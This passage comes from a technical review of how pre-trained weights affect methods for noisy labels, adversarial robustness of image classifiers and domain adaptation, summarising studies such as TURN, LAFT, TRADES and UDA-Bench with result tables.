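Moturu and colleagues used test accuracy to find the best epoch, which a team can't do in practice. A team can instead hold back some of the noisy data and stop training when accuracy on those noisy labels peaks. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (Ma, Hou and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach. With 50% evenly spread noise on PathMNIST, a plain network scored 93.8% at its best epoch, 93.0% at the epoch chosen with noisy labels, and 52.3% on average over the last five epochs. But on CheXpert, which contains chest X-rays with labels extracted automatically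 from doctors' reports, the chosen epoch scored 34.3%, below both the best epoch (43.1%) and the average of the last five (37.1%). A method that doesn't need a well-chosen stopping point may therefore be worth using even if it doesn't raise the best-epoch score.

### TURN: linear probing before fine-tuning

Heavy label noise can damage good pre-trained features, as Ahn and colleagues saw when they fine-tuned on data where 90% of the labels were wrong. Their method, TURN, therefore keeps the features fixed at first and trains only a final layer for 20 epochs, using GCE. It then computes every image's loss, splits each class into a low-loss and a high-loss group, and keeps equal numbers of low-loss images from each class. Finally, it fine-tunes the whole network on the images it kept, repeating the filtering before each of four epochs.

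They tested TURN on several pre-trained networks. The results below are best-epoch accuracies for ViT-B/16, a Vision Transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches.

| Data and noise | Plain fine-tuning | Plain linear probing | TURN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 60% spread evenly | 88.56 | 81.00 | 90.50 |
| CIFAR-100, 90% spread evenly | 63.43 | 64.61 | 84.53 |
| CIFAR-100, 40% moved to specific classes | 61.94 | 61.66 | 87.33 |
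| CIFAR-100, 40% depending on the image | 64.82 | 61.66 | 87.77 |
| Clothing1M, real errors | 68.98 | 67.83 | 70.28 |
| WebVision, real errors | 84.20 | 84.62 | 85.96 |

A method can still add more than 20 points to a strong checkpoint. When 60% of the labels are wrong but evenly spread across classes, plain fine-tuning already does well, probably because no single wrong class gets nearly as many labels as the right one. Moving 40% of the labels to specific wrong classes hurts plain fine-tuning far more, which leaves TURN much more room to improve on it.

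At 90% noise, TURN needs both of its stages. Its accuracy at the last epoch was 83.33%, but fell to 45.51% without linear probing and 45.90% without filtering.

On the two datasets with real label errors, TURN beat the better of plain fine-tuning and plain linear probing by 0.2 to 2.3 points on all five networks tested. Its margin depends on which of the two is used as the baseline. With a ResNet-50 on WebVision, TURN scored 85.36%, 7.4 points above fine-tuning but only 0.5 above linear probing.

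GCE's results varied with the checkpoint. With 60% evenly spread noise, it raised the accuracy of a fine-tuned Vision Transformer from 80.22% to 81.46% when the starting weights came from CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, but lowered it from 67.11% to 65.03% when they came from MSN, a self-supervised method. Differences this small could be due to chance. With image-dependent noise, fine-tuning with GCE scored about 1% on all six networks, no better than guessing. Because all six did so badly, this looks more like a training failure than a general weakness of robust losses.

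TURN's lead over DivideMix and UNICON is harder to interpret. Ahn and colleagues used those two only with linear probing in the main comparison to save computation, while TURN could adapt the whole network. In a separate timing test at 90% noise, TURN beat UNICON by 2.69 points and took about an eighth of the time.

### Pre-training on the task's own images

*Pre-train to Gain* tests a cheaper source of starting weights than a large outside dataset: the noisy dataset's own images, without their labels. This pre-training lasts 100 epochs. The main technique, SimCLR, teaches it to produce similar features for two altered copies of one photograph and different features for different photographs. Ten epochs of ordinary training on the noisy labels follow. The researchers compared this with random weights and an ImageNet checkpoint, using a ResNet-18 and averaging five runs:

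| Wrong labels, CIFAR-10 | From scratch | ImageNet checkpoint | Own images first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83.27 | 89.43 | 88.63 |
| 40% | 73.00 | 81.88 | 82.76 |
| 60% | 59.50 | 74.02 | 77.50 |
| 80% | 27.28 | 33.67 | 57.16 |

This table shows how much the plain baseline can vary. At 80% noise, two pre-trained baselines differ by 23 points, so the same method could look impressive or pointless depending on the baseline. The table includes no noise-handling methods, so it doesn't show how much they help.

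The network trained from scratch is a weak baseline at low noise. It scored 83.27% on clean labels, whereas a larger network trained from scratch for longer reached 96% in the 2019 study. But under heavy noise, longer training reduced accuracy, as it had in 2019. In 100-epoch runs on CIFAR-100 with 60% noise, the accuracy of the network trained from scratch peaked and then fell sharply, while the pre-trained network's accuracy declined more slowly.

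Pre-training on the task's own images also helps when the label errors were made by people. On the versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 labelled by annotators, it added between 3.7 and 6.0 points over training from scratch. On Clothing1M, 20 epochs of it were enough to outperform an ImageNet checkpoint. But on an object-outlining task with only about 1,500 training images, the ImageNet checkpoint did much better than pre-training on the task's images alone, and starting from ImageNet and then pre-training on those images did better still.

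### Real annotation errors

Artificial noise is convenient because researchers know which labels are wrong and can choose how many, which is rarely possible with real errors. *Beyond Synthetic Noise* (2019) introduced the first benchmark with controlled amounts of real web noise, in which annotators had checked every image's label. But artificial noise remained the norm, and Goswami, Sanil and colleagues, who built the AQuA benchmark, complained that most methods had been tested on a few image datasets under widely varying procedures.

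Human labelling errors don't always require a special method. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues trained a linear classifier on self-supervised features and achieved the best results to date on the human-labelled CIFAR data. They also gave a theoretical reason to take plain training seriously. They measured how much information the noisy labels give about the correct class at each data point, and used this to prove nearly matching upper and lower limits on the extra error that noise causes. Their experimental result compares different features as well as different methods, so it doesn't show how much a noise-handling method would add to the same features.

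The medical benchmark by Ma and colleagues comes closer, with ten methods and plain training on a ResNet-50. These are the accuracies at the epoch chosen with noisy validation labels:

| Data and noise | Plain training | Best of ten methods |
|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST, 50% spread evenly | 92.99 | 94.97 |
| PathMNIST, 50% depending on the image | 76.34 | 90.35 |
| DRTiD (eye images), real errors | 59.36 | 55.07 |
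| Kaggle DR+ (eye images), real errors | 67.17 | 67.49 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays), real errors | 34.31 | 39.42 |

The pattern resembles TURN's, with a small gain for evenly spread noise and a large one for noise that depends on the image. On real errors, all ten methods did worse than plain training on DRTiD, and the best of them barely beat it on Kaggle DR+. CheXpert is the exception, but there, selecting the epoch with noisy validation labels led to a poor choice for the plain network. Even these figures overstate the benefit a team can expect, because it has to choose a method before knowing which will do best.

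It is unclear whether these gains apply to pre-trained networks or to networks trained from scratch, because the paper doesn't state the ResNet-50's starting weights. On DermaMNIST with 20% wrong labels, the plain network averaged 80.0% accuracy over its last five epochs, while Moturu and colleagues list 73.1% for a standard ResNet-50 trained on *clean* labels. Pre-trained weights would explain the difference, but so might better training settings. Until the starting weights are known, the benchmark's rankings can't count as evidence about either kind of network.

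### Text classifiers and language models

Fine-tuning a pre-trained network has been standard for text for years. In *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?*, Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues (2022) tested four methods on BERT, a language model often fine-tuned to classify text. They stopped training every version, including the plain one, when its accuracy on noisy validation labels peaked. They also gave one method the true corruption matrix and another, Co-teaching, the true noise rate, neither of which a real team would have.

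The methods still added little. With artificial noise, the best of them beat plain BERT by less than 4 points at every noise level. The real noise came from news headlines in Hausa and Yorùbá that had been labelled by simple rules, such as assigning the topic "Africa" to any text that names an African country. On these headlines, the largest gain was under 1.5 points, although half of the Hausa labels were wrong and accuracy fell by up to 35% compared with training on clean labels.

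The losses may explain this. With artificial noise, plain BERT already gave wrong labels clearly higher losses than right ones, so the methods had little to add. With the rule-based labels, the two groups' losses overlapped much more, and none of the methods separated them better than plain BERT did.

One of the four methods, which learns a corruption matrix during training, had also been tested on a network without BERT's pre-training. Its inventors reported a 30% improvement on that older type of text classifier, while its largest gain on BERT was under 4 points. This comparison is suggestive at best, because the network, the datasets and the stopping rule changed along with the starting weights.

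In *Noise-Robust Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Language Models via External Guidance*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2023) found larger gains for some kinds of noise. They compared plain BERT with seven existing methods and their own, LAFT, which uses ChatGPT to label every training text. If ChatGPT's label matches the given one, LAFT treats it as correct, and in their tests about 99% of these matching labels were correct.

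| Data and noise | Plain BERT | Best of seven methods | LAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20Ng (20 topics), 40% spread evenly | 71.74 | 74.16 | 76.93 |
| 20Ng, 40% moved to similar classes | 59.65 | 70.99 | 81.97 |
| 20Ng, 40% depending on the text | 70.28 | 75.51 | 80.49 |
| SemEval, 16% real errors | 70.61 | 73.41 | 73.56 |
| TREC, 39% real errors | 67.42 | 69.83 | 72.34 |
| Hausa, 50% real errors | 47.80 | 48.34 | 51.71 |

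The 11-point gain on 20Ng is good evidence that existing methods can help a pre-trained language model when the label errors follow a pattern. In the first row, however, four of the seven methods scored below plain BERT. Both studies found that existing methods have almost no effect on Hausa. Part of LAFT's advantage comes from having a second set of labels, much as GLC benefited from its trusted data. ChatGPT's labels alone were correct for 75% of the 20Ng training texts, compared with 60% for the corrupted training labels.

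Wrong labels also hurt newer language models. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) flipped positive and negative labels on reviews before fine-tuning three models. With 40% flipped, accuracy fell from 94.41% to 57.72% for Qwen2 (0.5 billion weights), and from 94.12% to 85.13% for the much larger Llama-2. This is a severe test, because flipping half of the labels in a two-class task would leave no information. The results are also erratic, since Llama-2 did better with 30% flipped than with none. Still, the drop at 40% shows that there is room for a noisy-label method to improve accuracy, but the study didn't test any.

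The main comparisons for TURN, LiNC, LAFT and the four BERT methods all use pre-trained networks. They estimate G(pre-trained) without a matching G(scratch), so a team can use them to judge whether a method is worth adopting, but not to measure how much pre-training changed its gain.

### Rare classes

The 2019 study left open whether methods for rare classes still help after pre-training. None of the later studies above tests re-weighting or re-sampling from both random and pre-trained starting weights.

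The same goes for logit adjustment, a more recent remedy. During training, it adds the logarithm of each class's share of the data to that class's score. With 5,000 cats and 250 frogs, this raises the cat score by log 20, or about 3, relative to the frog score, so the network has to learn to score frogs higher to make up for it. At test time nothing is added, and the frogs keep their higher scores. This should arguably still help after pre-training, because although better features make frogs easier to recognise, the new final layer still learns from twenty times as many cats. Experiments would be needed to show how much it helps.

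In the medical benchmark, Co-teaching did worse than plain training when rare classes and wrong labels occurred together. On DermaMNIST, with 20% of the labels wrong, Co-teaching scored 74.4% at its best epoch and plain training 80.6%. Ma and colleagues traced this to Co-teaching's rule of treating a high loss as a sign of a wrong label. Rare classes are harder to learn, so their correctly labelled images have high losses too. Early in training, Co-teaching discarded every correctly labelled image of two of the seven classes, and it never classified any of their test images correctly.

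Overall accuracy can hide this problem. When the researchers removed images from PathMNIST until its largest class had 100 times as many as its smallest, Co-teaching beat plain training overall, 90.3% to 88.2%, but did worse on the rare classes. They then modified another method, DISC, partly by giving each class its own threshold for accepting a label. On DRTiD, at the epoch chosen with noisy labels, the changes raised DISC's accuracy from 44.3% to 58.2%, still about one percentage point below plain training.

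## Do the starting weights change which adversarial defence works best?

The 2019 study tested only one adversarial defence after pre-training, but later studies compared several. The ranking of the two most common training losses mostly stays the same. TRADES beats standard adversarial training when both start from random weights and, given enough training, when both start from pre-trained weights. For other choices, the best option does change with the starting weights. These include how much of the network to train, whether to begin with weak attacks, and which type of network to use. Many of these changes appear between two kinds of pre-trained weights, and only a few between pre-trained and random weights.

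### Standard adversarial training and TRADES

Both losses need attacked images. For an image *x* with label *y*, the attack searches within the set limit for an altered image *x*′ that makes the network's loss as large as possible. The usual search method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which nudges every colour value in the direction that raises the loss, pulls back any value that has passed the limit, and repeats.

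Standard adversarial training minimises the ordinary loss on the attacked image. If *p*_y is the probability that the network gives to the correct label,

L_standard = −log *p*_y(*x*′).

TRADES uses the ordinary loss on the *original* image and adds a penalty if the attack changes the network's predictions:

L_TRADES = −log *p*_y(*x*) + β Σ_j *p*_j(*x*) log [*p*_j(*x*) / *p*_j(*x*′)].

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of predictions match and grows as they differ more. The constant β sets the penalty's weight.

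Suppose a network that classifies photographs as cats or dogs gives a photograph of a cat a 90% probability of being a cat, and an attack lowers this to 60%. The standard loss is −log 0.6, or 0.51. With β set to 1, the TRADES loss is 0.105 for the original photograph plus 0.226 for the change in probabilities, or 0.33 in total. Only the first term uses the label, so the second is zero whenever the attack leaves the probabilities unchanged, even if the network's classification is wrong.

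The starting weights can come from ordinary pre-training, on unaltered images, or from robust pre-training, which uses adversarial training. In *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) write that robust pre-training takes a lot of compute and that nearly all widely used public checkpoints are ordinary ones. They add that most earlier methods for adversarial fine-tuning assume a robust checkpoint.

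### TRADES stays ahead, given enough training

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* is the broadest comparison of the two losses on pre-trained networks. It covers 1,440 configurations, combining 40 checkpoints, two losses, three tuning procedures and six datasets. The procedures are full fine-tuning for 50 epochs, full fine-tuning for 5 epochs, and linear probing for 50 epochs. The datasets are small, with about 1,000 to 7,000 training images each. Training always used one kind of attack, which could change each colour value by at most 4/255. Testing used clean images, attacks with the same limit, attacks under two other kinds of limit, and images with common damage such as blur and snow.

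The researchers ranked the 80 pairs of checkpoint and loss with a Borda count, which gives a pair points for every other pair it beats on each of the 30 combinations of dataset and test. After 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, TRADES ranks above standard adversarial training on 31 of the 40 checkpoints. It leads on 25 under linear probing and on 20, or half, after 5 epochs. Its advantage is largest on big networks. On networks built purely from attention layers, such as Vision Transformers, the two losses do about equally well on average.

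TRADES also came first in an earlier benchmark that trained networks from scratch, so its top ranking appears to hold with or without pre-training. But *A Guide to Robust Generalization* includes no networks trained from scratch, and the earlier benchmark used different conditions, so comparing the two can't show whether pre-training shrinks TRADES's lead.

The tuning also limits the comparison. Each configuration got 140 minutes of computing time to search for good settings, so slower networks got fewer trials. The researchers chose a fixed time limit because practitioners face similar constraints. They also fixed β at 1 so that TRADES would not have an extra setting to tune, but this may understate how well TRADES can perform.

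They also suggest that a robust checkpoint benefits from switching losses between pre-training and fine-tuning, because five of the six best results on individual datasets involved a switch. But all five robust checkpoints came from standard adversarial training, so switching always meant fine-tuning with TRADES, which tends to win anyway. After 50 epochs, TRADES leads on four of the five robust checkpoints (80%) and on 27 of the other 35 (77%), so these figures give no sign that switching itself helps.

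### Random and pre-trained weights with the same images

A pre-trained network has normally seen extra images, so its advantage could come from the extra data. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) removed that difference in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*. They adversarially trained networks on the standard ImageNet dataset (ImageNet-1k), starting from either random weights or the weights of ordinary networks already trained on the same images.

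They also varied the network. A ConvNeXt is a modern convolutional network, which builds features from small neighbourhoods of pixels, and an isotropic ConvNeXt is a variant laid out more like a Vision Transformer (ViT). Each normally begins by cutting the image into separate patches. They tried replacing this step with a few convolutional layers, called a convolutional stem. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack, at a limit of 4/255, after 50 epochs of adversarial training.

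| Network | From random weights | From ordinary pre-trained weights |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 37.1 | 41.6 |
| ConvNeXt-T with convolutional stem | 37.6 | 42.2 |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | 31.7 | 38.9 |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S with convolutional stem | 33.5 | 41.8 |
| ViT-S | 31.8 | 39.1 |
| ViT-S with convolutional stem | 34.4 | 44.3 |

Ordinary pre-training adds 4.5 to 9.9 points without any new images. Using checkpoints also trained on the larger ImageNet-21k changed the results by −0.4 to +0.2 points, so the extra data made almost no difference here. This may not hold for small datasets, since ImageNet-1k is itself large.

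The pre-trained networks had more training in total, because the ordinary training came on top of the 50 adversarial epochs. Singh and colleagues don't report a longer run from random weights with the same basic settings. Longer training closed the gap in the 2018 object-detection experiments, and it might close part of this one.

The new stem helps ViT-S more when training starts from pre-trained weights, adding 5.2 points compared with 2.6 from random weights. On ConvNeXt-T, it adds about half a point from either start. Part of the larger gain on ViT-S may come from extra training, since no public checkpoints with the new stem existed and the researchers gave those networks another 100 epochs of ordinary training.

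The order of the networks changes, however. With the convolutional stem, ConvNeXt-T leads ViT-S by 3.2 points when training starts from random weights but trails it by 2.1 points when training starts from pre-trained weights. This reversal isn't stable. ConvNeXt-T leads again, by 47.5% to 44.0%, with heavy data augmentation, which includes blending pairs of images and erasing parts of them. It also leads after 300 epochs, by 49.5% to 48.1%.

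The benefit of heavy augmentation also depends on the starting weights. When Singh and colleagues tried it on a ConvNeXt with random weights, training failed. With pre-trained weights, it added 4.9 points to ConvNeXt-T and 5.3 to the version with a convolutional stem. A researcher who had only trained from scratch would have rejected one of the most useful changes in the study. Another team, however, had successfully trained a much larger ViT from scratch with heavy augmentation over 300 epochs. On the small ViTs, heavy augmentation barely changed robust accuracy even after pre-training.

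### Which checkpoint is best depends on the tuning budget

In *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, robust checkpoints take the top three places after 5 epochs of full fine-tuning and also under linear probing. After 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, the best of them ranks ninth, and first place goes to a large ConvNeXt with ordinary pre-training on ImageNet-22k, fine-tuned with TRADES. That combination ranks 57th after 5 epochs.

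All eight pairs ranked above the best robust one use checkpoints pre-trained on more data than ImageNet-1k, while every robust checkpoint was pre-trained on ImageNet-1k alone. Their lead therefore doesn't show that robust pre-training stops helping once there is enough time to fine-tune. A fairer comparison uses the five types of network for which the benchmark has both an ordinary and a robust ImageNet-1k checkpoint. The table gives each checkpoint's rank out of 80, using whichever loss gave the better rank, and lists the ordinary checkpoint first.

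| Network | Full fine-tuning, 50 epochs | Full fine-tuning, 5 epochs | Linear probing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 10 / 9 | 28 / 8 | 31 / 6 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 15 / 26 | 40 / 1 | 38 / 3 |
| ResNet-50 | 64 / 36 | 71 / 2 | 34 / 5 |
| DeiT-S | 51 / 25 | 5 / 22 | 65 / 1 |
| ViT-B | 35 / 41 | 6 / 23 | 37 / 46 |

The reversal is clearest for ConvNeXt-T, where the robust checkpoint is far ahead under both restricted procedures but behind after 50 epochs. For ConvNeXt-B, the robust checkpoint's large lead shrinks to a single place. The robust checkpoint does better throughout for ResNet-50 but never for ViT-B. DeiT-S, another Vision Transformer, departs from the general pattern after 5 epochs. So some of the drop to ninth place reflects the amount of pre-training data, and the rest varies by network.

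The ranks also don't show how low accuracy was under the restricted procedures. The best average accuracy over all datasets and tests was 66% after 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, but only 26% after 5 epochs and 30% under linear probing. Under linear probing, one small network with an average accuracy of 3% ranks ninth, two places above a network that averages 27%. When networks are ranked by total accuracy instead, a robust checkpoint still comes first under both restricted procedures, but robust checkpoints fill only two of the top three places after 5 epochs and only one under linear probing.

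### When linear probing beats full fine-tuning

Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, found a clearer reversal. They compared six ways of adapting a checkpoint, all with standard adversarial training: full fine-tuning, linear probing and four methods in between. LoRA, for example, freezes the network and trains small matrices that adjust some of its layers.

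These are the accuracies under a ten-step attack with a limit of 8/255. Swin is a type of Vision Transformer, and Caltech256 is a collection of photographs of everyday objects.

| Network and dataset | Ordinary weights, full fine-tuning | Ordinary weights, linear probing | Robust weights, full fine-tuning | Robust weights, linear probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, Caltech256 | 25.9 | 0.5 | 36.7 | 48.2 |
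| Swin-B, Caltech256 | 34.8 | 0.6 | 49.1 | 54.5 |
| ViT-B, CIFAR-10 | 50.5 | 0.2 | 51.6 | 35.8 |
| Swin-B, CIFAR-10 | 51.8 | 1.6 | 59.1 | 37.3 |

On Caltech256, full fine-tuning is the best of the six procedures for both networks when training starts from ordinary weights, and the worst when it starts from robust weights. On CIFAR-10, full fine-tuning beats linear probing from either start, but on ViT-B, LoRA replaces it as the best procedure when the starting weights are robust.

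Linear probing does well when it starts from robust weights because it doesn't change them. Hua and colleagues checked this by adapting the robust Swin-B to Caltech256 with ordinary training, so that any resistance to attack had to come from the checkpoint. Linear probing kept 47.1% accuracy under attack, compared with 0.2% for full fine-tuning. Adversarial training added only 7.4 points to linear probing, but it provided nearly all of full fine-tuning's robustness.

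Whether the robust features are also *useful* depends on the dataset. Hua and colleagues therefore looked for a way to predict when linear probing would win. Using ordinary training, they measured

(linear probing accuracy − full fine-tuning accuracy) / full fine-tuning accuracy,

and calculated the same ratio for accuracy under attack after adversarial training. Across 51 networks and five datasets, the correlation between the two ratios was 0.896. When linear probing comes close to full fine-tuning in ordinary training, it tends to win in adversarial training. That gives a team a fairly cheap test, since ordinary training needs no attacks. The correlation is probably less certain than it looks, though, because the researchers paired every linear-probing run with every full fine-tuning run on the same dataset, and so counted each run several times.

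The result also depends on the attack's strength. The robust checkpoints had been trained against attacks of 4/255. On Stanford Dogs, a dataset of dog breeds, linear probing scored 73.5% under AutoAttack at that strength, well ahead of full fine-tuning (42.5%) and the other four procedures. At 8/255 it still beat full fine-tuning, by 30.9% to 20.1%, but fell behind the other four.

To combine the two approaches, Hua and colleagues proposed Robust Linear Initialization (RoLI). It trains the final layer alone on attacked images, then starts adversarial fine-tuning with that layer instead of a random one. This resembles TURN, the label-noise method that begins with linear probing to protect the pre-trained features.

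With full fine-tuning of a robust Swin-B, RoLI raised average accuracy under attack from 40.0% to 46.3% over five datasets. Two-thirds of that improvement comes from Stanford Dogs, where accuracy rose from 24.8% to 45.6%. Linear probing alone had reached 45.5% there, so the full fine-tuning that followed added almost nothing. On the other four datasets, the gain was between 0.5 and 6.3 points. RoLI seems unlikely to help an ordinary checkpoint in the same way, since adversarial linear probing produces almost no robustness from those weights.

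### Starting with weak attacks

Ngnawé and colleagues found that adversarial fine-tuning at full strength from the first epoch can stop a network that starts from an ordinary checkpoint from learning the task at all. With perturbations limited to 4/255, accuracy began to rise at around epoch 10 on Caltech256, epoch 25 on photographs of car models and only after epoch 30 on photographs of aircraft types. Training lasted 50 epochs, so the networks had little time left to learn the harder tasks.

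Their remedy, Epsilon-Scheduling, changes the attack limit during training. If ε is the final limit, the limit at epoch *t* is α(*t*)ε, where

α(*t*) = 0 for *t* < 12, (*t* − 12)/25 for 12 ≤ *t* < 37, and 1 from epoch 37 on.

The network thus learns the task from ordinary images first, then meets gradually stronger attacks. The researchers tested the schedule on ordinary and robust checkpoints. These are the accuracies under attack at 4/255, with the fixed limit first and the schedule second:

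| Network | Aircraft, ordinary weights | Aircraft, robust weights | Cars, ordinary weights | Cars, robust weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 2.8 → 13.2 | 43.3 → 34.8 | 4.9 → 19.1 | 49.3 → 43.4 |
| Swin-B | 4.8 → 32.0 | 56.5 → 49.9 | 29.7 → 43.2 | 60.1 → 54.2 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 4.5 → 38.0 | 62.0 → 49.7 | 43.2 → 57.7 | 68.4 → 63.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 2.9 → 11.1 | 41.8 → 36.2 | 2.9 → 19.3 | 45.8 → 44.2 |

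The schedule helps in all eight comparisons with ordinary weights and hurts in all eight with robust ones. For Swin-B on aircraft, its effect changes from a gain of 27.2 points to a loss of 6.6. This is the most consistent reversal in this section. A team that tested the schedule only on robust checkpoints would have discarded it, even though the ordinary checkpoints that most people have need it to produce a usable network.

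The pattern is weaker elsewhere. On Caltech256, the easiest of the tasks, the two approaches usually finish within about a point of each other, whichever weights they start from. The fixed limit gave better accuracy under attack in nine of the 30 combinations of six ordinary checkpoints and five datasets. The schedule improved accuracy on clean images from both kinds of weights. For Swin-B on aircraft, clean accuracy rose from 7.7% to 73.8% with ordinary weights and from 74.0% to 77.2% with robust ones. Whether the schedule is worth using on a robust checkpoint therefore depends on how often the team expects attacks.

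Ngnawé and colleagues tuned the learning rate and one other setting using only the fixed limit, then reused those values for the schedule. This should favour the fixed limit, which makes the schedule's wins from ordinary weights more convincing and its losses from robust weights slightly less so. They also chose the schedule's timing using an ordinary checkpoint. The ConvNeXt-B comparison is also flawed because its ordinary checkpoint was trained on ImageNet-22k and its robust one wasn't. The other three networks show the same reversal without that difference.

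Ngnawé and colleagues report that, in earlier work on training from scratch, gradually raising the attack limit helped Vision Transformers but did little for ResNets. Their own schedule considerably helped an ordinary pre-trained ResNet-50 on aircraft and cars. The schedules and datasets differed, so this is only weak evidence that the method's benefit also depends on whether training starts from random or ordinary pre-trained weights.

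The best defence may depend on how a checkpoint was pre-trained as well as how robust it is. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) starts from a CLIP checkpoint, which researchers usually make robust by fine-tuning it on attacked images with class labels. Matching attacked web images to their captions, as in CLIP's own pre-training, worked significantly better, with an average accuracy of 35.6% under attacks of up to 1/255. Adding terms that regularise the network's features and outputs on attacked images raised this to 38.4%. The experiments changed the training data along with the loss and used only CLIP, so they don't show whether class labels would work better for a checkpoint pre-trained on labels.

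## Do the starting weights change which method handles distribution shift best?

The starting weights sometimes change which method is best, but the evidence differs in kind from that on label noise. Nearly everyone who works on distribution shift starts from a pre-trained network, and none of the five studies below also runs the same methods from random weights, so the reversals they report are all between one checkpoint and another. Such a reversal means that a ranking measured on one checkpoint may be wrong for another, not that pre-training makes a method useless. The interaction here is the difference between a method's gains from two checkpoints.

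The starting weights change the rankings most among methods that adapt a network to unlabelled images and among methods that protect its robustness during fine-tuning. For methods that help rare subgroups, the size of the gain varies a lot with the starting weights, but the same method usually ranks first.

### Adapting to unlabelled images

Suppose the team needs to sort clip art and has plenty of it, but has labels only for photographs. Unsupervised domain adaptation trains on both the labelled photographs (the source) and the unlabelled clip art (the target). The baseline is a network fine-tuned on the photographs alone.

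DANN (2016) adds a small classifier that learns to tell from the features whether an image is a photograph or clip art, and trains the backbone to make that classifier fail. CDAN (2018) also gives the classifier the network's class predictions, which helps to match cats in photographs with cats in clip art. AFN (2019) increases the magnitude of the features. MDD (2019) trains two label classifiers to disagree on target images while the backbone learns to remove the disagreement. MCC (2020) penalises the network for splitting its probability between classes on target images.

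Researchers usually compared these methods on ResNets pre-trained on the standard ImageNet. In *A Broad Study of Pre-training for Domain Generalization and Adaptation*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2022) tried them on two much larger networks, Swin-L and ConvNeXt-XL, pre-trained on the 14.1 million images of ImageNet-22K. The table shows accuracy on Office-Home, which has 15,000 images of everyday objects. The source domain is photographs, and each figure is the average accuracy over three target domains: art, clip art and product pictures.

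| Network | DANN | CDAN | AFN | MDD | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 63.9 | 69.7 | 69.8 | 71.7 | – |
| Swin-L | 86.6 | 88.4 | 85.7 | 86.5 | 88.3 |
| ConvNeXt-XL | 86.7 | 89.5 | 85.5 | 86.4 | 88.9 |

MDD beats CDAN by 2.0 points on the ResNet-50 but trails it by 1.9 and 3.1 points on the larger networks. AFN ties with CDAN on the ResNet-50 but comes last on the larger networks. On DomainNet, a collection of 586,000 images in six styles, MDD is less accurate than no adaptation by 3.6 points on Swin-L and 2.5 on ConvNeXt-XL, while CDAN improves accuracy by 5.3 and 5.9 points. On wildlife photographs from cameras in new locations, DANN lowers accuracy by 13 points on Swin-L and 15 on ConvNeXt-XL compared with no adaptation, and CDAN raises it by at most one point.

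One possible explanation is that the newer methods needed different settings on the larger networks. Kim and colleagues checked this for CDAN and MCC by varying each method's main setting, and found that the best value was the same on small and large networks. They didn't report the same check for AFN or MDD, the two methods that fell furthest.

It is harder to say whether the gains shrank. Kim and colleagues copied the adapted ResNet-50 scores from earlier papers, in which the unadapted network averaged 51.7% over the same three targets. When they trained an unadapted ResNet-50 themselves, it reached 64.1%. CDAN gained 5.6 points on Swin-L. Its gain on the ResNet-50 was 18.0 points over the older baseline but also 5.6 over the newer one. DANN's ResNet-50 gain was 12.2 points over the older baseline and slightly negative against the newer one.

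### One set of code for every method

In *UDA-Bench*, Kalluri, Ravichandran and Chandraker (2024) ran the published code for several methods with the adaptation switched off. This should have given the same baseline each time, but the results varied widely. One method's code used a deeper classifier, for instance, and another's averaged its predictions over ten crops of each test image. These disagreements led them to rebuild the methods in a single framework.

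They then compared five networks of roughly equal size, all pre-trained on the standard ImageNet. For DomainNet photographs and clip art, the best method raised the ResNet-50's accuracy by 20% relative to its baseline, or about 9 points. The best relative gain was only 7% with Swin, or about 4 points, and 10% with DeiT. Swin scored 55.5% without adaptation, higher than the best adapted ResNet-50 at 54.5%.

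The ranking of the methods also changed with the network. CDAN was the most accurate on Swin, ConvNeXt and DeiT, but MCC did best on ResMLP, which uses neither convolutions nor attention. PMTrans, a recent method designed for Vision Transformers, had been compared with older methods running on a ResNet-50. When all the methods used the same DeiT, PMTrans did worse than CDAN on DomainNet.

Because every network had learned from the same ImageNet photographs, extra pre-training data can't explain these changes. But the network's design and its weights still changed together. Another experiment in *UDA-Bench* comes closer to isolating the weights. It kept the ResNet-50 and pre-trained it with labels on a million images from one of three sources: ImageNet, Places (scenes) or iNaturalist (plants and animals). Subtracting the unadapted accuracy gives these gains:

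| Target and pre-training images | No adaptation | MemSAC | ToAlign | DALN | MDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip art, ImageNet | 41.5 | 9.3 | 7.8 | 6.1 | 0.9 |
| Clip art, Places | 35.1 | 6.8 | 3.4 | 4.1 | −0.2 |
| Clip art, iNaturalist | 33.8 | 4.9 | 3.9 | 3.5 | −1.5 |
| Bird drawings, ImageNet | 50.2 | 12.7 | 12.6 | 11.3 | 9.6 |
| Bird drawings, Places | 40.8 | 13.4 | 14.5 | 9.9 | 10.3 |
| Bird drawings, iNaturalist | 58.8 | 8.6 | 8.7 | 8.0 | 5.0 |

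The ranking barely changes with the starting weights. MemSAC comes first or within about a point of first in every row, and the methods that swap places mostly had similar scores. This suggests that much of the reshuffling in the other comparisons came from the network's design, though CDAN and MCC aren't in this table.

The table also shows that the methods can add either less or more when the baseline is better. For bird drawings, the gains are smallest from the iNaturalist weights, which give the best baseline, while for clip art the gains are largest from the weights with the best baseline. On a third task, recognising places in Asia after training on places in the United States, all four methods lowered accuracy from all three sets of weights.

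Whether pre-training uses labels also matters. When the same ResNet-50 was pre-trained on the ImageNet images with SwAV, a self-supervised method, its accuracy on bird drawings before adaptation was only 31.6%. MemSAC raised that accuracy by 20.2 points, compared with 12.7 points when it started from the weights trained with labels.

To save computation, Kalluri and colleagues used each method's default settings and the same optimiser for every network. They also used the test results to decide when to stop training, which could help some methods more than others.

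### Accuracy on the worst group

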